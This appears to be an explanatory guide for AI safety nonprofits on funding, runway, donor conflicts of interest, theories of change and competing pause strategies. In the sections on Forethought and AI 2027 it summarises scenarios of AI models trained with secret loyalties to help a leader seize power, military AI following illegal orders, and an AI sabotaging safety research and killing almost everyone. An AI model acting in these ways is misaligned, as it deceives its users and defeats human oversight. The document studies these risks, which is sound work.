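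When one funder provides most of a field's money, its judgement, including its mistakes, affects the whole field. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the EA Forum, compares this to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. The comparison fits AI safety less well than some other causes, because Longview, SFF and others also fund it.

Coefficient Giving accepts much of the criticism. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admits that it was slow to increase spending on technical safety research as better AI models made that research more useful. It also says that Good Ventures declines some promising grants, and that some conservative policy groups may be a poor fit for the foundation. Critics also complain that large funders neglect advocacy.

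Who the donor is matters especially in policy work. A conservative group gains credibility from conservative donors, and a European group from European ones. According to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, an earlier EA Forum post, probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American funder.

Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees therefore want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures. This makes outside gifts worth more than their face value. If an institute lets one funder supply at most half its budget, each outside dollar lets it accept another dollar from that funder. With a limit of 40%, each outside dollar lets it accept about 67 cents.

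Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* why arguments over such choices rarely end. Environmental funders can measure water quality or emissions, but funders trying to prevent an AI catastrophe have no series of past catastrophes to learn from, and if none happens, nobody can tell which grant helped. These funders have to use indirect signs, and they choose those signs based on what they already believe about AI.

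Critics say that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI helped speed up AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant bought some influence over safety. Both sides rely on guesses about what would have happened without the grant.

Campos and Schiff also warn that a movement that depends on a few wealthy donors takes on those donors' risks, as the Bankman-Fried scandal showed, and they suggest seeking broader public support. Schiff is an outsider, an academic who studies technology policy, but Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk and has received money through SFF.

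### Calculating runway

Runway is how long an organisation can keep spending at its planned rate from its reserves:

runway in years = reserves ÷ planned yearly spending

MIRI (2025) expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves if it raised nothing more. Its middle estimate of spending for 2026 was $8 million, so the reserves would last 15 months. MIRI aims to hold at least two years' spending, which is $16 million at that rate, so it would be $6 million short.

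Planned growth accounted for a little of the gap. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, and at that rate $10 million would have lasted about 17 months.

The money that followed changed its position:

- Expected reserves at the end of 2025 = $10 million
- December fundraiser, including SFF's $1.6 million match = $3.4 million
- Anonymous donor = $2.9 million
- Dustin Moskovitz = $10 million
- Total = $26.3 million

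This would last 3.3 years at $8 million a year, or 2.6 years at $10 million, which is near the top of MIRI's projections. The total is a rough estimate, partly because MIRI kept spending while the gifts arrived. MIRI says it "roughly tripled" its reserves, which would put them nearer $30 million.

The next table uses MIRI's $8 million budget to show what a leader can decide at each level of reserves. The first two rows are based on how long an SFF round takes, and the others on MIRI's plans.

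| Runway | Reserves | What the leader can now decide |
|---|---|---|
| Under 8 months | Under $5.3 million | Whether to seek emergency gifts, cut posts or close in good order |
| 1 year | $8 million | To wait for the result of a full grant round, with a few months left to wind down if it fails |
| 15 months | $10 million | To keep the present team for a year and perhaps add one or two people |
| 2 years | $16 million | To build a new team or start a project that lasts longer than a year |
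| 2.5 years | $20 million | To raise spending to $10 million and still hold two years' reserves |
| 3.3 years | $26.3 million | To spend a year without raising money and still hold two years' reserves at $8 million |

When MIRI had 15 months of runway, it did not know whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, and it said this was partly because of funding. It also expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. After the two large gifts, it said it could hire and plan far more confidently.

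Salaries and other staff costs make up about two-thirds of MIRI's planned budget, so it could not make its money last much longer without losing people. The same is probably true of most think tanks, because they own and buy little. If a leader waits until the last few months to cut spending, the best researchers will already have started looking for other jobs.

The formula overstates how long reserves will last if they include money that the institute cannot freely spend. An institute that spends $2 million a year and has $3 million in the bank appears to have 18 months of reserves. But if a donor gave $2 million of that solely for a training course, which costs $500,000 a year, the rest of the institute has only $1 million. It spends $1.5 million a year, so it will run out in eight months. Promised grants don't belong in the calculation either, because they may never be paid, as happened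 to some of the Future Fund's grantees.

A long runway also has drawbacks. People who expect transformative AI within a few years have reason to spend now, while they can still affect how it arrives. Donors who expect much more funding to arrive next year also have reason to prefer groups that can use a gift today. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pandemics, made this argument in December 2025 about the money he expected from Anthropic.

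### Money from Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the charitable commitments that depend on its shares.

| Source | Estimated value | Terms | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | $112 billion at the listing price of $83 | 80% of their shares; not legally binding | Part after about 180 days; the rest within 365 days |
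| Employees, with company match | $23 billion plus a $53 billion match, at $95 a share | About half the staff take part | For most shares, within 180 days |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 | 5% of the company's shares, in a company-owned fund | No timetable |

Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. A gift of $1 million in shares becomes $4 million if it comes from a longer-serving employee and $2 million if it comes from a newer one. These values change with the share price, which fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day of trading to $87.64 two trading days later.

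The pledges from Anthropic's founders are the largest item and the least certain. The company's listing documents describe them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money, how much they will give or when.

Lock-ups, which bar existing shareholders from selling for a set period after a listing, delay the rest. The 180-day lock-up lasts until about mid-May 2027, though it could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up ends by November 2027. Pollard (2026) writes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring.

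Even then, many gifts will go first to donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for charity and later recommend where it should go. No law requires these funds to make yearly payouts. Someone then has to choose the recipients, and Coefficient Giving's staff already say they have too few grantmakers for the money available.

Not all of the money will go to work on AI, either. Pollard describes charities in global health and animal welfare preparing for the same donors. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the Public Benefit Fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving, which would exclude the main activity of some advocacy groups.

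An institute should therefore leave this money out of its runway until it arrives. With six months' reserves in December 2026, it would run out in June 2027, within weeks of the first large gifts. With 15 months' reserves, it would last until March 2028, after the founders' lock-up ends, and could wait to see whether the money comes.

### Judging AI companies with their shareholders' money

Some think tanks test AI companies' models, rate the companies' safety practices or propose laws to regulate them. If Anthropic's staff and founders become the main donors to these think tanks, the think tanks will depend on people who lose money when Anthropic does badly.

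*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026), an EA Forum essay, makes the fullest case against this arrangement. It argues that the problem arises even if no donor asks for a favourable report. Anthropic employees share colleagues, information and advisers, so many will sincerely prefer groups whose work fits with the company's continued growth. Groups that want to halt AI development will receive less money and grow more slowly. On this view, a watchdog loses its independence once it relies on money it would lose by publishing a finding that hurt its donors, even if it has never needed to publish one. The essay compares this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs.

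Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, describes a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, wrote that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which gives it an interest of its own here.

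Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that AI safety grants mostly circulate within one community of researchers and activists. Williams's *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) says that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Campos and Schiff compare friendships between people who build AI and people who try to restrain it to close friendships between oil executives and environmental activists. They think these ties may stop funders from backing work that is hostile to the industry, but they also credit the ties with successes, such as company heads signing CAIS's statement about extinction.

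There are three replies to this objection. Anthropic employs thousands of people, some of whom may disagree with its policies and fund its critics. Governments and older foundations, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to pay for similar work, which could reduce Anthropic's share of the funding. And groups funded by Anthropic's investors have not always favoured the company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, also funds SaferAI, which has lowered Anthropic's rating three times. The paper still objects to this arrangement, because a drug evaluator in that position would have to disclose the conflict whatever its findings.

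Moskovitz is a weaker counterexample than he first appears. He was an early investor in Anthropic and gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants an international halt to the race to superintelligence. But his fortune came from Facebook, and a spokesperson has said that he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it. An employee whose whole wealth is in Anthropic shares faces a stronger temptation.

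So far there is little evidence that Anthropic money has changed any think tank's findings, but most of the money has yet to arrive. The essay's test is whether funding derived from Anthropic shares exceeds 40% of the total for AI safety nonprofits within five years. That is easy to imagine. If other funders gave about $1.8 billion a year, as the bulletin's estimates for 2026 suggest, Anthropic's donors would need to give $1.2 billion a year to reach 40%. This is about 1.6% of the estimated value of the employees' pledges and the company match. The risk of influence is greatest for groups that grade companies or advise on binding rules, since a small change in their conclusions could be worth a great deal to shareholders.

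Refusing some gifts is the clearest safeguard, but organisations differ on which ones they refuse. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher, takes no money from frontier AI companies and currently none from their employees. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. At the time of Transformer's report, CAIS, MIRI and the research group FAR AI had published no policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

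A ban on direct gifts can miss money that comes through an intermediary. An Anthropic employee may give to a fund that supports the institute, and the institute may never learn the donor's name. To exclude this money too, an institute would have to ask its grantmakers where their money comes from, and some may be unable or unwilling to answer.

Disclosure costs less. An institute can name its large donors, state which of them own shares in companies it studies, and repeat this in any report about those companies. Readers can then discount the findings. But the institute still depends on those donors, and disclosure does not work when gifts are anonymous.

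Raising money from many donors reduces the harm any one of them can do by leaving, but only if they are independent of one another. Fifty Anthropic employees who each give $50,000 are not independent, because their wealth depends on one share price and a single critical report could offend them all.

Reserves make the other safeguards easier to keep. Suppose an institute with an $8 million annual budget gets 30% of it, or $2.4 million a year, from shareholders of a company it is about to criticise. If its other income held steady, $4 million in reserves could replace those gifts for 20 months, and $16 million could replace them for more than six years.

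## Writing a plan and comparing it with the alternatives

An institute with two years' money still needs a plan for spending it. One way to write a theory of change is to start from the goal and work backwards to the institute's own staff, by answering six questions:

1. What should change? "Lower catastrophic AI risk" is too broad to plan from. "AI companies spend no more than a fifth of their computing power on research" is narrow enough to check.
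2. Which decision would bring the change about? It may be a law, a treaty or a company's safety policy.
3. Who makes that decision? The plan should name a committee or an official, because nobody can telephone "policymakers".
4. What would move them? A regulator may want proof that a rule is workable, while a senator may want to know how voters feel about it.
5. What can the institute supply? The answer has to fit its staff. Five economists cannot promise a new kind of chip.
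6. What has to be true for each step to lead to the next? These assumptions should be specific enough for events to prove them wrong.

### One proposal, step by step

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox (2026), for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. He fears that AI would then improve itself faster than people could check it. One policy he suggests would require each AI company to use 80% of its computing power to serve customers and 20% to develop better AI. He wants the United States to regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules.

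An institute that backed this rule would need Congress to pass it and the president to sign it. Legislators might respond to voters' worries about AI, or to evidence that the rule would not give China the lead. The institute could draft a bill, provide a method of checking compliance and brief committee staff. The estimates in the table are Kokotajlo's unless otherwise attributed.

| Step | Assumption | Evidence or problem | Strength |
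|---|---|---|---|
| The institute drafts a workable limit | Inspectors can tell research from customer service | A company could relabel research as service to an internal customer | Uncertain |
| A legislator introduces the bill | Legislators' staff read proposals from small institutes | US Vice President Vance read *AI 2027* | Moderate |
| Congress passes it and the president signs | Enough of them will accept slower AI research | AI rules are popular with the public but not in Congress or the administration, according to Dickens | Weakest |
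| Officials enforce it | They can find nearly all the relevant chips | About 99% of the computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare | Fairly strong |
| China slows down too | Chinese developers depend on American advances, or Beijing matches the rule | Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress | Uncertain |
| Researchers use the extra time to make AI safe | The time is long enough | Even a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone | Uncertain |

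The vote in Congress is the weakest link because members would not pass the rule if left to themselves. *Still on the "figure out agency and train up an aligned AGI unilaterally" path?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes a strict test for such links. A real plan may rely only on actions that the planner can take alone and on things that other people will do by default. Taken literally, this would rule out all advocacy, which exists to change what other people would do. The test is still useful for finding steps that the planner only hopes will happen.

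The least likely step deserves most of the attention. Suppose, for illustration, that the vote has a 10% chance of success and each of the other five steps has an 80% chance if the earlier ones succeed. The whole plan then has a 3.3% chance of success. Doubling the chance of the vote to 20% doubles this to 6.6%, but raising one of the other steps from 80% to 90% only raises it to 3.7%. If the institute can't affect the vote, it should look for a different proposal. Kokotajlo's list also includes chip tracking and whistleblower protection, which require less from Congress.

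A detailed plan for the world can still lack a theory of change for the institute that wrote it. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on it, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries behave naturally. This is a reasonable way to write advice for a government, but an institute also has to explain what would lead the government to take it. *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* asks whether there is any bill that readers could urge their representatives to support, and an institute can at least write such a bill.

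Commenters in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* disagree about whether the scenario will reach lawmakers. One thought it too strange for people who spend their days on ordinary politics. Another guessed that politicians' staff would read it and that its authors would be more likely to become advisers. This commenter noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had interviewed Kokotajlo, and thought the interview would have been less likely without *AI 2027*.

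The AI Futures Project also recommends "scenario scrutiny", in which the planner tries to write a detailed, plausible story where the proposal succeeds. Its staff think most AI policy proposals fail this test because the writer discovers missing steps or unpleasant side effects. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) says that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth.

One weakness of stories is that vivid events seem likely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the scenario, complained that readers could not easily tell its aims from details added for realism. Kokotajlo's team put the chance of the deal, or something like it, at only 5–20%.

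### Tests for choosing between plans

A plan with a weak step may still be better than the alternatives. Leaders can compare plans by importance, tractability, comparative advantage, time to results, possible harm, reversibility and how little others are doing on the problem.

A plan's importance is how much the risk would fall if the plan worked, and its tractability is how far extra work would improve its chances. More important plans are often less tractable. Dickens wants bills that could prevent extinction on their own. He also likes the idea of making companies' published safety policies legally binding, which he thinks would be easy to advocate for but too weak to prevent extinction.

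Neglect matters because the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the next few. Dickens estimates in the survey's summary that work on getting safety policies adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research. Dickens also cites Jason Green-Lowe, then at the Center for AI Policy, who found three governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe was an advocate himself and based his count partly on LinkedIn profiles. A shortage of people can also mean that others tried the work and gave up, so a founder should talk to people who used to work in the area before treating the shortage as an opening.

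On tractability, Dickens cites SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that passed the legislature but was then vetoed. He takes this as a sign that a law is within reach, whereas he thinks researchers are nowhere close to making advanced AI safe. The comparison is a little unfair, because passing a single state law would be a much smaller achievement than solving the technical problem.

A team's comparative advantage lies in the useful jobs it does better than others could. Dickens left technical research out of his survey partly because people with more expertise were already looking for gaps there. The AI Futures Project had good reason to write a forecast-based scenario. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, ranked second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest.

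How long a project can take to produce results depends on how soon transformative AI is expected. According to the summary of Dickens's survey, much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. A leader who expects it sooner should ask what a project would have produced if it had to stop after 18 months.

Possible harm is harder to judge, because people rarely publish accounts of damage they did by accident. Dickens believes early warnings about AI backfired by convincing people that the technology was important, which encouraged them to build it. He thinks campaigners can avoid this mistake by emphasising the danger. But he says some people he respects expect advocacy to backfire by default, and he does not understand why.

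Reversibility is whether anyone could undo the result if it turned out badly. Legislators can amend a poor law, as Dickens points out, but people disagree about whether a halt to AI development could be undone. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that although some past moratoriums on technologies ended quickly, others became permanent bans. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this fear is misplaced. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. AI's commercial value supports her view, since many people would want to restart development.

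Restarting could be dangerous. Kokotajlo points out that chips would continue to accumulate during a slowdown, so if the deal then collapsed, companies could race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. His team proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. An institute faces a similar problem with its reputation, because if it campaigns against a company, it will probably find it hard to return later as a neutral adviser.

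### A worked example with illustrative numbers

Suppose an institute has to choose between two projects. The research project would produce 2 units of benefit after six years, and the advocacy project would produce 1 unit after two years. Neither is worth anything if transformative AI arrives first. These numbers are illustrative.

Let *m* be the median number of years until transformative AI arrives, so that it has an even chance of arriving within *m* years. In a simple model, the chance that it has not arrived after *d* years is 2^(−d/m). If *m* is 4, the chance is a half after four years and a quarter after eight. The expected values are:

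- Research = 2 × 2^(−6/m)
- Advocacy = 1 × 2^(−2/m)

Research is worth more when 1 − 6/m is greater than −2/m, which means that *m* is more than 4 years.

Now suppose the advocacy has a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good. Its value before the adjustment for timelines is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 units. Then research is worth more than advocacy when 2^(4/m) is less than 5, so the break-even median falls to about 1.7 years.

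| Median *m* in years | Research | Advocacy | Advocacy with a 30% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Directors can use this calculation to find out what they disagree about. With a median of 2 years, which is close to Kokotajlo's estimate for the automation of AI research, advocacy is worth twice as much as research if advocacy cannot do harm, but research is worth more once the chance of harm passes 25%. Two directors with identical timelines could therefore choose different projects because they disagree about that chance, and arguing about forecasts would waste their time. With a median of 8 years, research is worth more even if advocacy cannot do harm, so the directors would not need to agree on the chance of harm.

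But all the inputs are uncertain. In the version without harm, the break-even median would fall from 4 years to 2.5 if research were worth 3 units instead of 2, and rise to 6.8 years if it were worth 1.5. Nobody can measure those units, since they stand for reductions in the chance of an event that has never happened.

Timelines are nearly as uncertain. The summary of Dickens's survey gives a 25–75% chance of transformative AI within 5–10 years. In this model, that implies a median of anywhere from 2.5 years (a 75% chance within five years) to 24 years (a 25% chance within ten). The break-even of 4 years falls inside that range, so the forecasts alone don't show which option is better.

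The model also gives transformative AI the same chance of arriving in each remaining year, although many forecasters expect some years to be much riskier than others. It assumes that research cannot do harm, and it counts no benefits before the sixth year. It treats the projects as separate, although advocates may need the research to know what to ask for. A leader should change each input in turn, see which changes reverse the result, and investigate those inputs rather than rely on the final number alone.

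### Which future to plan for

A project's value also depends on how governments and companies behave before superintelligence arrives. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities by the political will each requires and the time it would leave for safety work. *AI 2040* uses the same letters and adds Plan S, for shutdown.

| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work, by Greenblatt's estimate |
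|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China slow down together under a deal that each can check | 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead, in *AI 2040*, by sabotaging rival projects | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | The race continues, and a small team inside a company does what it can | Very little |
| S | Governments shut development down | No estimate |

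The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, although Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S and doubts that Plan A would work as written. In a LessWrong discussion of the project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The team does not recommend Plan S, because they think a shutdown agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for.

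People who do not expect superintelligence in the near future reject the whole list. The writer Timothy B. Lee said the scenario seemed so implausible that he did not know where to start. Mowshowitz, who does expect superintelligence soon, agrees that someone with Lee's view should oppose Plan A, because on that view it would have downsides and no benefits.

In October 2026, Alexander started an argument among people who do share the worry. His post, "Against SURA", criticised a position he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, its supporters think that an AI company that takes the danger seriously must stop work even if its rivals carry on, and that worried employees should quit, including those who work on safety. They also want countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others.

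Alexander supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. According to Mowshowitz (2026), who disagrees with him in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander argues that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures without a pause, where the outcome may depend on whether the leading companies take safety seriously. Those futures become more dangerous if the most careful companies and employees leave the race. Alexander therefore thinks it sensible to work for a pause while preparing for its failure. He uses "Plan C" more broadly than Greenblatt does, to cover all futures without a global pause.

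The estimates from Kokotajlo's team help test this argument. If Plan A has a 20% chance of happening and an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, it contributes 17 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The other 80% of futures contribute more if their chance of avoiding catastrophe is above about 21%. If Plan A has only a 5% chance, that threshold falls to about 4.5%. Someone who thinks humanity has a one-in-three chance without a deal should take Alexander's point seriously, but someone who puts it at 1% should devote almost all their resources to getting a deal.

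An institute still can't tell from this where its own work would help most. Even if most of the hope lies in futures without a pause, one more researcher might do very little to improve them. Mowshowitz accepts that a pause is unlikely and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that a moderate campaign for companies to stop would damage safety work inside them, and he thinks it might even help.

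Geoffrey Irving gives the best reply in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), where he says Alexander attacked an extreme version of the idea. In Irving's version, one company stops its research on more capable AI, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes training if the other companies don't follow. The company can start without negotiating a common definition of a pause, because it knows its own teams and can decide which should stop.

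This largely answers Alexander's objection, because the careful company keeps its staff and can return to the race. It also answers an older question, from *AI pause will likely backfire*, about what happens if a stop-gap pause never leads to a global one. The company would still lose some of its lead, and if that lead were only a few months, it could not pause for long.

Alexander might reply that a promise to pause if others do would be safer. Irving argues that such a promise isn't necessarily easier to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Irving's version has a milder form of the same problem, since someone would have to decide when the others had failed to follow.

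Other replies defend a more complete stop. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that governments could not easily ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closed because it feared its own product. This is plausible, but it depends on how officials would react to such an unusual event. They might start negotiating with China, or let a less careful company buy the chips.

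Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Alexander's fallback itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with the plans of people who openly want America to dominate AI. In his view, both amount to claiming "we are the good guys" and then deciding to accelerate. His objection has force because every company in a race can make that claim about itself.

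*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's answer. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. He supports racing only after both have failed. This differs from wanting to race, though a company that expects both pauses to fail may put little effort into either.

The two sides disagree less about an institute's daily work than their language suggests. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* recommends describing them as people working on different plans, not as camps for and against racing. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, separates three things that safe development needs: progress on safety, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to hold AI back when necessary. Better measurement of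 risk would help under either plan, since governments need it to justify a pause and companies need it to know when to slow down.

Some work does force a choice. An institute that publicly urges AI company employees to resign will struggle to advise the same employees on safety. An institute that takes donations from these employees should check Alexander's argument with extra care, because its conclusion lets the donors keep their jobs. Mowshowitz thinks that the world as a whole should prepare for both futures, but that a single group doesn't have to. An institute with a staff of five can reasonably put everything into one plan if other groups are working on the other.

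## Choosing research and getting it used

Small institutes that commit to one plan most often choose research, if Green-Lowe's count of three governance researchers for every advocate is roughly right. The basic argument for research is that someone has to work out an idea before others can adopt it. Forethought's *Donate* page cites early writing on AI risk by Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, which helped start much of today's safety work. But these are the successes, and nobody has counted the equally strange ideas from the same years that led nowhere, so the success rate of such work is unknown.

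Mistakes in research are usually easy to fix. An institute can correct a paper within days, whereas repealing a bad law requires another majority in the legislature. The bigger problem is lost time. MIRI, for example, gave up its main technical programme after years of work.

Researchers outside the AI companies can also say things that employees cannot, and readers have less reason to distrust a forecast when its author has no commercial interest in it. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years of AI, which held up well, and OpenAI hired him a year later. The job limited what he could say in public, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and his promised sequel did not appear while he worked there. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it.

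The case against research is that it often fails without anyone noticing. A failed bill usually leaves a record of who opposed it, but an unused paper stays on the website and looks no different from the useful ones. Some papers are too abstract to suggest any action, and others never reach the person who could act. Research can also be too slow. The AI Futures Project took more than a year to turn its first draft into *AI 2027*, and by then the lead author already expected events to happen later than the story described.

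### Forethought and AI-enabled coups

Forethought looks for important questions that few people are studying. Its founders think misalignment has received most of the attention partly because early researchers explained so thoroughly why it matters, so they look for other problems that still need that kind of explanation. Their list includes how to govern an automated army, what rights digital minds should have and who should own resources in space. They also study how the future could go very well, while most similar work covers only how humanity could survive. Forethought published over 20 papers in its first year.

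One of them, *AI-enabled coups* (2025), starts from the fact that seizing power has always required many people. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse. Advanced AI could do their jobs and so remove this check. A president might command military AI systems that follow illegal orders. The head of an AI company might train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users but would help him take power. A small group might also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup. The paper also proposes safeguards.

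The idea spread quickly among people who already followed AI risk. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, ranked extreme concentration of power as the world's second most pressing problem and told Forethought that the institute's research was one of the main influences on the new ranking. But 80,000 Hours is a friendly audience, since Will MacAskill co-founded both organisations. Forethought also advises staff at leading AI companies about the risks it has described.

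Forethought said in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it wanted to ensure "more systematically" that its research led to action. Its plans for 2026 divided its work on coups by who could act on it. It would help technical researchers find ways to detect secret loyalties, and work with AI companies to add checks to their security rules so that nobody could secretly alter a model. It would hand its work on military command structures to organisations better placed to pursue it. Forethought planned for about 13 full-time posts on its basic budget of $4.1 million, and an institute of that size is unlikely to have the contacts to change military procedure itself.

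Forethought has also made Stefan Torges, its head of strategic initiatives, responsible for this work. He looks for specific people who can carry a finding forward and helps them do so. This is sensible because researchers who have finished a paper usually want to start the next one. But the public plan names no company or official, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it worked. A good test would be whether a large AI company now checks its models for secret loyalties when it had not already planned to.

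### Writing *AI 2027* and finding readers for it

The AI Futures Project tried to reach a much larger audience. Eli Lifland of the project explained in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that people often warned that AI might take over but rarely described how it would happen. He wrote the first draft of a scenario in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined them in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

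Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the story in *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They report that they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In these exercises, 8 to 14 players take roles such as the US president or the head of the leading AI company, and spend about four hours acting out what each would do as AI improves.

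In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating its programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. Over about a year, OpenBrain's AI then improves itself until it far surpasses people at every mental task. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and by 2030 the AI has killed almost everyone. In the other they switch to a safer design, which works, although they have only a few months to test it.

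The team had wanted a happier ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months. They couldn't write one that seemed politically realistic, and they tried again in *AI 2040*.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and the AI Futures Project gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. US Vice President JD Vance says he has read it, according to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. Lifland had put the chance of this much attention at only about 10%. By September the AI Futures Project (2025) had raised $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

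The team also wanted other researchers to build on the scenario, and offered prizes for the best alternatives. Lifland was disappointed with the response, and told AXRP that people had produced few good follow-up works, considering how many had read the scenario. However, the Centre for Future Generations did seek informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, when it wrote its own scenarios for Europe.

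Donors noticed that the team had more researchers than people who could get the research used. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who donated a small amount, wrote that he would be much more optimistic about the team's influence on policy if it hired someone with substantial lobbying experience. Austin Chen, who approved the project's page on the funding site Manifund, suggested hiring people who could write for a wide audience before adding another researcher. The group has since appointed a managing director whose work includes communications, media relations and the tabletop exercises.

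### Revising the forecast

The year in the title, 2027, was the one the authors thought most likely, but many readers took it as a firm prediction. The authors' median dates were later. A forecaster's most likely year can come before the median. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the cumulative chance does not reach 50% until the end of 2030.

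The table gives the authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | First draft of the scenario |
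| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Work on the timelines model moved Kokotajlo later and Lifland earlier |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland corrected errors in the model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland moved later after results from a new model |

Newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his prediction to a later date. The group complained that several had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The complaint is fair, but the group had contributed to the confusion. At the launch, Kokotajlo predicted AI systems "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

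The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AGI will arrive before 2028. The estimate Kokotajlo gave on the 80,000 Hours podcast, late 2028 for automating AI research, is therefore out of date.

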